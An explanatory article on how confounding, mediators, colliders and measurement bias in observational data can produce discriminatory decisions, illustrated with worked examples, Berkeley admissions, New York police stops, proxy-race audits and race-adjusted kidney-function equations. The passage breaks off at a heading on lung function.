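# How confounding and measurement bias in observational data lead to discriminatory decisions

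## How a difference between groups in the data becomes a rule about people

Observational data, such as hospital files, arrest registers and benefit claims, record what happened to people in the ordinary course of events. No researcher assigned these people to different conditions, as one would in an experiment. When analysts split such records by a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex, race or nationality, on which the law restricts unequal treatment), the groups usually differ. For example, one group may fall ill more often or default on more loans. Officials, insurers and courts may then use the difference to decide who gets a treatment, a loan or release from jail, either through a written rule or through a statistical model fitted to past cases.

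A difference between groups can be counted correctly and still be a poor basis for judging the people in them. Confounding and measurement bias can both cause this without anyone intending harm. In confounding, another variable is associated with both group membership and the outcome, producing a gap that group membership did not cause. In measurement bias, data are recorded less accurately for one group than for another, so some or all of the gap may exist only in the records.

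### A gap that comes from another variable

Researchers often set out their assumptions about such cases in a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from smoking to lung disease means they assume that smoking affects lung disease. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) gives the usual definition of a confounder as a variable that causes both the exposure under study and the outcome. Age, for instance, makes people exercise less and also raises their blood sugar. This definition does not fit sex and race well, because little in a person's life causes either. For protected attributes, a confounder can be defined more loosely as a variable that is associated with both group membership and the outcome but is not a result of group membership. For example, an immigrant community may be younger than the rest of a country simply because most of its members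 arrived recently.

Suppose a disease strikes 1% of young people and 10% of old people each year, in both group A and group B. Group A is 70% old and group B is 30% old. If each group has 1,000 people, the counts are as follows.

| | Young people | Cases among the young | Old people | Cases among the old | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 3 | 700 | 70 | 7.3% |
| Group B | 700 | 7 | 300 | 30 | 3.7% |

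The crude risk, which is not adjusted for age, is almost twice as high in group A, but people of the same age have the same risk whichever group they belong to.

If a health service has 1,000 places in a prevention programme and its managers treat the crude figures as a fact about the groups, they will offer every place to A. They will serve 300 young members of A, whose risk is 1%, and turn away 300 old members of B, whose risk is 10%. The programme will reach 73 of the 110 people who will fall ill. If the managers selected people by age instead, the same 1,000 places would cover every old person in both groups and reach 100 of the 110. When the decision imposes a burden, the error harms different people. An insurer who prices by group charges young members of A for a risk of 7.3% when their risk is 1%.

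To adjust for age, an analyst compares A with B inside each age band, then averages the differences, weighting each band by its share of the whole population. Here both differences are zero, so the average is too. The method depends on having the right variable in the data and measuring it well. As Ho points out, nobody can prove that an observational study has accounted for every confounder.

### A gap that comes from the recording

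Adjustment does not correct errors in the recorded outcome. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of a factory where supervisors watch one group of workers more closely than the rest. The supervisors will find more mistakes in that group even if everyone makes the same number. This is measurement bias, a systematic recording error that differs between groups.

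Measurement bias does the most damage when it affects the outcome that a model learns to predict. Engineers can seldom observe the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. For example, arrests are used as a proxy for crime, and a health algorithm that researchers examined in 2019 used cost as a proxy for illness. Label bias is a systematic gap between the proxy label and the true outcome. A model's inputs can also carry measurement bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

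In another example, groups C and D each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 (10%) have a disease. Doctors detect 80% of the cases in C and 40% of those in D, perhaps because members of D live further from a clinic. The recorded rate is therefore 8% in C and 4% in D. Because the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, the error can be corrected by division. Dividing 8% by 0.8 and 4% by 0.4 gives 10% for both groups. But the records do not contain the detection rates, so someone has to find them another way, such as by testing a random sample of each group.

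Checking calibration, a common test of a model, will not expose the problem. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that among people with a score of 8%, about 8% turn out to have the outcome. A model that gives 8% to members of C and 4% to members of D is perfectly calibrated against the records but wrong about the disease in both groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls a related failure the "biased ruler effect". The researchers deliberately corrupted image labels and kept the clean ones for comparison. On a set of face photographs, heavier corruption made the accuracy gap between groups appear to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against the clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

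More data of the same kind will not help either. With a million people in each group, the recorded rates would still be 8% and 4%, only with narrower margins of error. Suresh and Guttag contrast two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and he fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates job candidates and gives women low scores. Collecting more examples doesn't help him, because his labels are human ratings and the new ones are biased in the same way as the old.

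*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for this. In experiments on seven datasets, the researchers removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and separately changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They tested every model on unaltered data. Removing people mattered less than earlier research had suggested, and changing labels mattered more. However, the unaltered data could still contain existing errors. One dataset concerns reoffending, where the usual label is a new arrest, so any bias from policing remained in the test labels.

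### When the "confounder" is a mediator

The same numbers in the table for A and B could describe men and women, with smokers in place of old people and non-smokers in place of young people. The crude risks would still be 7.3% for men and 3.7% for women, and the gap would still vanish on adjustment. But smoking is a mediator here, a variable through which group membership affects the outcome, because being a man in this imaginary society makes a person more likely to smoke. Adjusting for smoking therefore removes the route by which the difference between men and women arises, whereas adjusting for age removed a distortion.

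Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. The crude gap measures how much more often men fall ill than women, whatever the cause. The adjusted gap shows whether a man and a woman with the same smoking habits face different risks. An analyst who calls smoking a confounder, adjusts for it and reports that "sex has no effect" is presenting the adjusted gap as if it were the crude one.

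This mistake matters most where the mediator may itself carry discrimination. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (2021) uses the standard example, in which gender affects occupation and occupation affects income. If employers steer women into badly paid occupations and then pay everyone in an occupation alike, a comparison within occupations finds no gap and misses the steering. Whether a mediator excuses a gap is partly a moral and legal judgment. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) imagine an employer who hires candidates with different political beliefs at different rates. They think candidates' records of community service could justify the difference, but their home addresses typically could not.

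In medicine, the variables that could be either confounders or mediators are often other illnesses. *Are racial and ethnic disparities in brachial plexus birth injuries explained*, a study of nerve injuries in newborns, adjusts for the mother's age but treats obesity and diabetes as possible mediators of the differences by race. *Mediation Analysis to Investigate Differences in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Stage* does not separate the two roles, describing its intermediary variables as "often referred to as mediators or confounders". The same ambiguity affected the COVID-19 figures by sex and ethnicity.

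A statistical test cannot determine whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Among 3,013 respondents to the Health Survey for England, Ho compared people who met the recommended level of physical activity with people who did not. The active group's HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, was 2.7 units lower. Adjusting for age, sex and education cut the difference to 1.8, or 1.7 with a more flexible model, and also adjusting for obesity cut it to 1.5. If obesity keeps people from exercising, it is a confounder and 1.5 is the better estimate, but if exercise prevents obesity, it is a mediator and 1.5 understates the effect of exercise. The regression is the same in both cases. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, make the general point that statistical measures alone cannot separate the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data.

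Timing can help distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, explain that a family's economic position at a child's birth may confound a comparison by race, whereas that child's income in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, interpret the racial difference that remains after adjusting for early-life position as the inequality that would persist if the groups had started from equal positions. Few researchers spell out such an interpretation. Of the 836 empirical studies from 2013 to 2016 that Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, 62% controlled for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only about a third of those gave an explicit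 reason.

Adjustment can also create a gap where none existed. A collider is a variable that two others both cause, and selecting people by it can create a correlation between its causes. Binkyte and colleagues describe hiring data drawn from labour union records, where liberals are more likely to join a union and so are people who get the job. In an extreme hypothetical case, half of 100 liberal and half of 100 conservative applicants get the job, and the records include everyone who is liberal or got the job. The records then contain 100 liberals, 50 of whom got the job, and 50 conservatives, all of whom got it. An employer who hired both groups at the same rate therefore appears to have hired 100% of conservatives and only 50% of liberals.

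### From record to decision, and back to the record

These errors affect people through a series of ordinary steps. Someone records events, and an analyst compares groups or fits a model. An organisation turns the result into a rule or a score, and staff apply it to individuals. Their decisions affect what is recorded next, which is why Suresh and Guttag describe the process as cyclic.

Suppose that health officials respond to the recorded rates of 8% in C and 4% in D by moving tests from D to C. Detection rises to 90% in C and falls to 30% in D. The recorded rates become 9% and 3%, so C's rate is now three times D's instead of twice, although no more people in C are sick. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe this loop for clinical models. Doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, which is called undertesting. Researchers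 preparing the data commonly count untested patients as healthy. The model then underestimates the undertested group's risk, and doctors who follow its scores test that group even less.

Deleting the group from the model's inputs does not reliably break the loop. Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting creates no performance gap between groups if the groups do not differ in their inputs or in the risk that goes with each input. In the example of C and D, such a model would give everyone 6%, which is equally too low for both groups. Real groups are rarely that alike. Postcodes, names and job histories correlate with protected attributes, so a model can recover much of the deleted group information from them.

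The law treats the two routes differently. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, as when a health service reserves its places for group A. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group without adequate justification, as when the service reserves places for postcodes where almost everyone belongs to A but cannot show a good medical reason for doing so. Plečko and Bareinboim note that unintended discrimination mostly falls under disparate impact, where an organisation may defend a rule by showing business necessity, and a crude gap between groups in the records can look like evidence of that necessity.

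### Why a good prediction can make a bad policy

The crude association is enough for some predictions. A hospital planning beds for a district where group A lives can multiply the population by 7.3% and get the right number, whatever the cause. This works as long as the pattern holds, which may not be long. If young people leave group B until it is 70% old, its risk rises to 7.3%. A rule based on last year's group rates would then be out of date, but one based on age would still work.

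The effect of a policy based on a pattern in data depends on why the pattern exists. In a well-known case, a model fitted to the records of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, which lowered their death rate. Sending them home because of their low risk scores would have deprived them of that care.

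Similarly, a clinic can rely on the recorded rates of 8% for C and 4% for D to predict how many diagnosed patients it will have next year, as long as testing stays the same. But the same rates would mislead a ministry deciding where to look for undiagnosed disease, because doctors have missed 20 sick people in C and 60 in D.

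## 1970s onward: testing decisions for discrimination with statistical controls

Since the 1970s, researchers and courts have looked for discrimination by comparing observational records of decisions, such as university admissions and police searches, across groups. The result can depend heavily on which other variables they hold constant. The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973.

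### Berkeley's graduate admissions

Berkeley admitted 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. In 1975 Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published an analysis in *Science* that broke the figures down by department. The table shows figures from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* for the six largest departments, which had over a third of all applicants.

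| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Female applicants | Male applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women's admission rate was 15 percentage points lower than men's in the combined figures, but higher in four of the six departments. The combined gap arose because about half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in combined data disappears or reverses when an analyst splits the data by another variable.

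Adjusting the University of Pennsylvania's figures for department, as the earlier example did for age, gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this gap comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, and the differences in the other five departments almost cancel out. Across the whole campus, Bickel and his colleagues found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

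This is good evidence that admissions committees did not generally turn women away for being women. It does not settle whether women suffered an injustice, because department choice is a mediator, meaning that an applicant's sex can influence which subject she pursues, which then affects her chance of a place. Bickel and his colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If so, adjusting for department removes part of the disadvantage from the figures. A university could also cut places in the subjects women prefer without creating a gap inside any department. The table leaves out qualifications, so we cannot tell whether the women who applied to department A were stronger candidates than the men and deserved an even higher admission rate. Methods for splitting a gap into the separate paths that produce it came in 2017 and 2018.

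### Controlling for too little and for too much

Regression lets an analyst hold many variables constant at once. For a yes-or-no decision, the usual form is

log-odds of a favourable decision = a + b × group + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The x's are the controls, such as income and credit history, and b is the gap that remains between members of different groups with the same control values. Researchers have used this approach in hundreds of studies of schools, employers, police forces and hospitals. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes two opposite ways b can mislead.

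Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose loan officers consider applicants' payment histories, which differ on average by race, but the researcher's data do not include them. The researcher may then find apparent discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues call this problem typical, since researchers can rarely measure everything a decision-maker saw.

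Adding every available variable as a control can cause included-variable bias, which hides discrimination that operates through one of the controls. The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrated this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which left far fewer of its Black employees eligible. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal whatever the company's motive. The case established the doctrine of disparate impact.

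At a similar hypothetical company, 60 of 100 white workers and 20 of 100 Black workers have diplomas. The company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else, so 30% of white workers and 10% of Black workers are promoted. A regression that controls for diplomas shows no gap, because diploma holders in both groups are promoted at the same rate of 50%. Controlling for diplomas hides the gap that the diploma requirement caused. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would also hide redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, although in that case the discrimination was intentional.

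Banning such controls would not work either, because a postcode can stand in for race and also hold legitimate information about a loan. Ayres suggested keeping doubtful variables but capping their influence at a justifiable level, which is hard to determine in practice. More elaborate adjustment has the same problem. *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) estimates each person's probability of belonging to the protected group and uses it to reweight people outside that group, so that the two groups have a similar mix of characteristics. Its candidate controls are variables that correlate strongly with both the group and the decision. Duke Power's diploma would qualify as a candidate, so the result depends on the expert who makes the final selection. The paper gives working hours, which are often shorter for women, as an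 example of a confounder, but they are more plausibly a mediator between sex and pay.

### Judging decisions by their results

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for discrimination that needs no statistical controls. If a bank holds everyone to the same standard, he argued, its Black and white borrowers should repay at the same rate, even if fewer Black applicants qualify. A higher repayment rate among Black borrowers would suggest that the bank lends only to exceptionally safe Black applicants. Researchers have applied this outcome test to police searches, loans and scientific publishing.

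The outcome test can mislead because it compares average repayment rates, while a lending standard affects the people close to the cut-off. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance treats the two groups alike. But its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black applicants.

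The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose white applicants have a 99% or 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have a 99%, 92% or 50% chance, and the bank requires at least 90% from white applicants but 95% from Black applicants. The bank then refuses Black applicants with a 92% chance, although it would lend to white applicants with the same chance. Borrowers in both groups still repay 99% of the time, so comparing their repayment rates does not reveal the discrimination.

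### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues' alternative, risk-adjusted regression, compares how decision-makers treat people who pose the same risk. They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. During a stop, an officer who believes the person is armed may frisk them, quickly patting down their outer clothing. The researchers asked whether officers frisked people of different races at the same rate when those people were equally likely to have a weapon.

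To estimate that likelihood, they first trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009. The model used everything on record before the frisk, including the place, the suspected crime, the reasons for the stop and the person's race, to predict whether an officer would find a weapon. Race belongs in this model because leaving out a protected attribute can distort the estimates. In reoffending data, for instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without gender overstates women's risk. The researchers then used the model to estimate the risk of every person stopped in 2010 and 2011, including those whom officers did not frisk.

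The second step was a regression with race and estimated risk as its only inputs:

log-odds of a frisk = θ(race) + g(risk)

Here g describes how frisks increase with risk, and θ is the gap between racial groups at equal risk. Other variables matter only to the extent that they help predict weapons. "Furtive movements", a reason officers often gave for stops, can no longer explain away a gap unless people who move furtively are more likely to be armed.

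The last step was a sensitivity analysis for things that officers noticed but did not record. The model is trained only on people whom officers chose to frisk, a problem known as selective labels. If those people gave suspicious answers that nobody wrote down, the model will overestimate the risk of people who look similar in the data but whom officers let go. Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They let it be common or rare in each racial group and recalculated the gap for each combination. To check whether tripling was severe enough, they hid 20 of the recorded reasons for stops in simulated data where they knew the true gaps. The resulting range still contained the true values.

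The table shows the odds of a frisk relative to those for white pedestrians, under each form of adjustment.

| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Ordinary regression with all suitable recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The gap widens after adjustment for risk because the model's estimate of the average chance of carrying a weapon was higher for the white people stopped, at 2.7%, than for the Black people (1.5%) or Hispanic people (1.7%). Ordinary regression shrinks the gap by controlling for factors such as furtive movements, which correlate with race but are poor predictors of weapons. The risk-adjusted gaps remained in the sensitivity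 analysis.

The two regressions correspond to different legal claims. Jung and colleagues also simulated stops in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. Ordinary regression found almost no gap, which correctly indicated no disparate treatment. But there was disparate impact, because the simulated officers still relied on poor predictors of weapons that correlated with race. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people.

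An average gap can hide differences across risk levels. In the real data, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk, but less often at high risk. Which of the two groups fared worse on average therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels.

Frisks suit this method unusually well because their main purpose is to find weapons, and officers can see whether they have found one. But if the recorded outcome is biased, the risk estimates from the first step will be biased too. In the earlier example, doctors detect 80% of the cases in group C and 40% in group D, so among people with the same recorded risk, members of D are twice as likely to be sick. If doctors treated both groups at the same rate at each level of recorded risk, a risk-adjusted regression would find no gap and miss the undertreatment of D. Arrests cause a similar problem when researchers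 use them to measure crime.

### People the police never stopped

Risk-adjusted regression on police records compares only people whom officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that race may already have affected who enters those records. If race and behaviour both influence whether officers stop someone, being stopped is a collider, and comparisons among stopped people can mislead even when the analyst controls for every relevant circumstance of the encounter.

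In a made-up example, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing a serious offence and another 100 are doing something slightly suspicious. The officers stop all the serious offenders, but they stop the slightly suspicious people only if they are minority civilians. They use force in 40% of the stops for serious offences and 10% of the others.

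| | Stops | Uses of force | Force per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White civilians | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Minority civilians | 200 | 50 | 25% |

Officers used force against ten minority civilians in stops that would not have happened if the civilians had been white, but the police records would suggest that officers treat white people more harshly.

Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made had the person been white, which is one half here. The effect of race on force, among minority civilians whom the police stopped, is

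(minority force rate − white force rate) + ρ × white force rate

In the example, this is −15 + 0.5 × 40 = 5 percentage points, and 5% of 200 stops is the ten people. The correction assumes that officers report all force and that they would still have stopped any white person they stopped if that person had belonged to the minority. It also assumes that officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances after the analyst adjusts for the recorded factors, and that force is at least as likely in stops that would have happened regardless of race as in discriminatory stops.

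The researchers used this approach to reanalyse about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had studied. When they ignored discrimination in the stops, they estimated that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Correcting for it raised the estimate to 39%. It also raised the estimated number of people handcuffed because of discrimination from about 10,000 to about 56,000.

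These corrected figures depend on ρ. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that one can learn almost nothing about ρ from police records alone, so they took their value from earlier research on stops in New York. In their 2026 *Corrigendum*, they report that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for Black civilians instead of 0.32, and that correcting it changed some estimates slightly but none of the conclusions. An *Erratum* (2020) had already corrected a misquoted figure for how many Hispanic suspects officers pushed against a wall because of race. The revised minimum was 22 per 1,000 encounters, not 26, whereas Fryer's approach implied 2.4.

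With better data, analysts would not have to guess. If traffic cameras, for example, could count everyone officers encountered, an analyst could calculate the rate of force per encounter instead of per stop. In the example above, those rates would be 5% for minority civilians and 4% for white civilians.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that a biased first decision need not prevent researchers from studying discrimination in a second one. They consider a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge someone. The officer's perception of the person's race may have influenced the arrest, but the arrest happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. Researchers can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same file had given a different race.

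An analyst can recover the answer from data on arrested people alone if two conditions hold. The first, subset ignorability, requires that among arrested people with the same recorded case details, the race a prosecutor perceives is unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide if the file listed one race or the other. In practice, the data must include nearly everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. The second, overlap, requires that each kind of case include people of both races. The analyst can then adjust for the kind of case, just as for age.

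Gaebler and colleagues simulated arrests and police reports that were both biased against Black people. Estimates of discrimination in charging were accurate when the analyst had the reports and too low when the analyst did not.

They then examined felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white arrestees, a difference within the margin of error. The rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women. An unmeasured factor as influential as criminal history could not have reversed the sign of either estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have reversed the sign of the estimate for race. The finding of little racial discrimination in charging is therefore plausible but far from certain.

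Much of the dispute is about which quantity to measure. In the made-up example, officers use force in 40% of serious stops for both groups, so there is no discrimination in the decision to use force once a stop has begun, but there is discrimination in the process as a whole, and it harms ten people. Gaebler and colleagues' method can measure only discrimination in the decision to use force, and only if the records show how serious each stop was. They also concede that police use of force is a hard case, because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and has seen the person's race from the start. Knox and colleagues' objection therefore largely stands for the use of force.

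Fair charging decisions can also pass on the effects of unfair arrests. In the county's drug-possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly the same rate. Yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, a much larger share than in the county's population.

### When auditors have to guess race

All these tests require the analyst to know each person's race, but US law generally bars lenders from asking about it except for mortgages, so auditors often infer it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, infers race from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and data on where each racial group lives; a newer version also uses first names. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Insurance regulators also contemplate the use of inferred race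 in Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York circular.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that when an auditor puts guessed race labels into a regression, each group's estimate becomes a weighted average of the true values for everyone who received that label. If the true gap in price between Black and white customers is $10, and a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, the estimated gap falls to $7.50, even if every white label is correct. Such errors usually pull minority groups' estimates towards the majority's.

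The researchers tested this on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Of the voters guessed to be Black, 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as white. Monthly premiums were $2.66 higher for voters who described themselves as Black than for those who described themselves as white. Mixing the groups through wrong guesses should have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the regression on guessed race gave $3.42. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters shrank, as expected.

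The figure was inflated because the errors were not random. The method uses addresses, so it tends to assign people to the racial group that dominates their neighbourhood, and its errors follow a similar geographic pattern to insurance prices. Even after controlling for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). The size of this effect may be specific to the data, since each premium was a ZIP code average rather than a price a customer paid. Still, an auditor who has only guessed labels cannot assume that the true gap is larger or smaller than the estimate.

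### US disparate-impact law since April 2025

The legal force of these tests depends on whether anyone enforces the rules against disparate impact. In the United States, the doctrine comes from statutes, not the Constitution, and covers only certain areas, such as employment under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and housing under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". In it, he directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and the attorney general to begin repealing the related rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department repealed its own version of those rules in December 2025.

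Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers over a rule like Duke Power's. But they now get less help from federal agencies, which makes private lawsuits and state law more important. Some states go further than the federal statutes, and Jung and colleagues give Illinois and California as examples.

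## 1999 onward: race corrections in clinical formulas and errors in medical devices

Race has often influenced medical decisions openly, whereas tests for discrimination usually look for a hidden influence. To make estimates more accurate, researchers took average differences between Black and white study participants and built them into formulas that doctors then applied to every patient. The best-documented case is the formula for kidney function.

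### The kidney formula

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring GFR is slow and expensive because a clinic has to put a tracer into the patient's blood and time how quickly the kidneys remove it. Doctors therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. But creatinine also depends on muscle mass, diet and some drugs, so a muscular person can have the same creatinine level as a slight person with weaker kidneys.

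The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a US trial of low-protein diets, measured both creatinine and GFR in 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Researchers fitted an equation to data from 1,070 of the patients, checked it on the other 558 and published it in 1999. Black participants had higher creatinine than white participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so the researchers included race in the equation. To explain the difference, they cited earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. A simplified version published in 2000 multiplied every Black patient's estimated GFR by 1.21.

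In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) write that study staff assigned ethnicity by looking at participants' skin, and that the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other participants as white. They also criticize the explanation, because the earlier muscle studies behind it relied on convenience samples and unvalidated measuring tools.

In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies and published a more accurate successor. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in the others, so the new equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation is

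estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 has an estimated GFR of 18.0 if the clinic records him as white and 20.8 if it records him as Black. In the United States, patients begin to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. The man's waiting time can start now if he is recorded as white, but if he is recorded as Black, it can't start until his kidney function falls to the level at which the equation would give a white man 17.3. If kidney function falls by two units a year, a Black patient will start about 16 months later than a white patient with identical test results.

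### Whether the coefficient was right

If the Black patient has more muscle than a typical white man of his age, 20.8 may be the better estimate. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the coefficient on these grounds. It cites a US national survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% higher in Black than in white people, and other studies in which the difference persisted after adjustment for age, sex, height and weight. On this view, the coefficient reflects higher creatinine in Black people at a given level of kidney function, not better kidneys.

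An average of 11% still leaves a lot of variation within each group. The equation gave a Black bodybuilder and a frail Black pensioner the same 15.9% increase, although the pensioner has little muscle to justify it.

Mohottige and colleagues report that equations with the coefficient also performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent in Europe. These results suggest that the coefficient does not describe something Black people have in common. One likely reason for the poor performance is that many of the Black participants behind the 2009 equation came from a single study of Black Americans with high blood pressure. That study enrolled no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants had an annual income below $15,000.

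Measuring body composition directly might make race unnecessary in equations that estimate kidney function. A British study, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, cites an analysis of a US cohort in which the ethnic difference shrank from 20% to 3.3% once the equation included body composition. Other papers, including *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation*, state that body composition does not explain the whole difference.

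### The 2021 equation and the transplant queue

Deleting the coefficient from the 2009 equation lowers Black patients' estimates by about 14%, because 1 ÷ 1.159 is 0.86. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* points out that more Black people would then count as having kidney disease or a more advanced stage of it. In 2021 the CKD-EPI group instead fitted a new equation without race and compared each option's estimates with measured GFR in a separate set of patients. The table shows the median errors they reported and the estimates for the 50-year-old man.

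| Equation | Estimate if Black | Estimate if not Black | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with coefficient | 20.8 | 18.0 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, coefficient deleted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 19.1 | 19.1 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old coefficient was too large for these patients, but deleting it produced a bigger error in the other direction. The 2021 equation gives estimates between the two. Its error for Black patients is about as large as the 2009 equation's, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. The case for it therefore depends mostly on which errors do more harm. A low estimate leads to earlier diagnosis and an earlier place in the transplant queue, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the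 kidneys clear.

In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant rules, required hospitals to use race-neutral estimates for new registrations. Black patients already on the list kept their late starting dates. In January 2023 the network told hospitals to look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the coefficient and credit them with the lost time. By March 2024 the United Network for Organ Sharing, the organisation that managed the list, had counted more than 14,300 corrections, which credited patients with about two years on average.

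Correcting a date requires an old blood test that shows when the patient would have crossed the threshold. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 patients at one hospital were eligible for a review. Staff corrected the dates of 109, who gained a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7, but another 104 lacked the laboratory records. This kind of remedy works least well for people who had little medical care while their kidneys were failing.

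### Lung function

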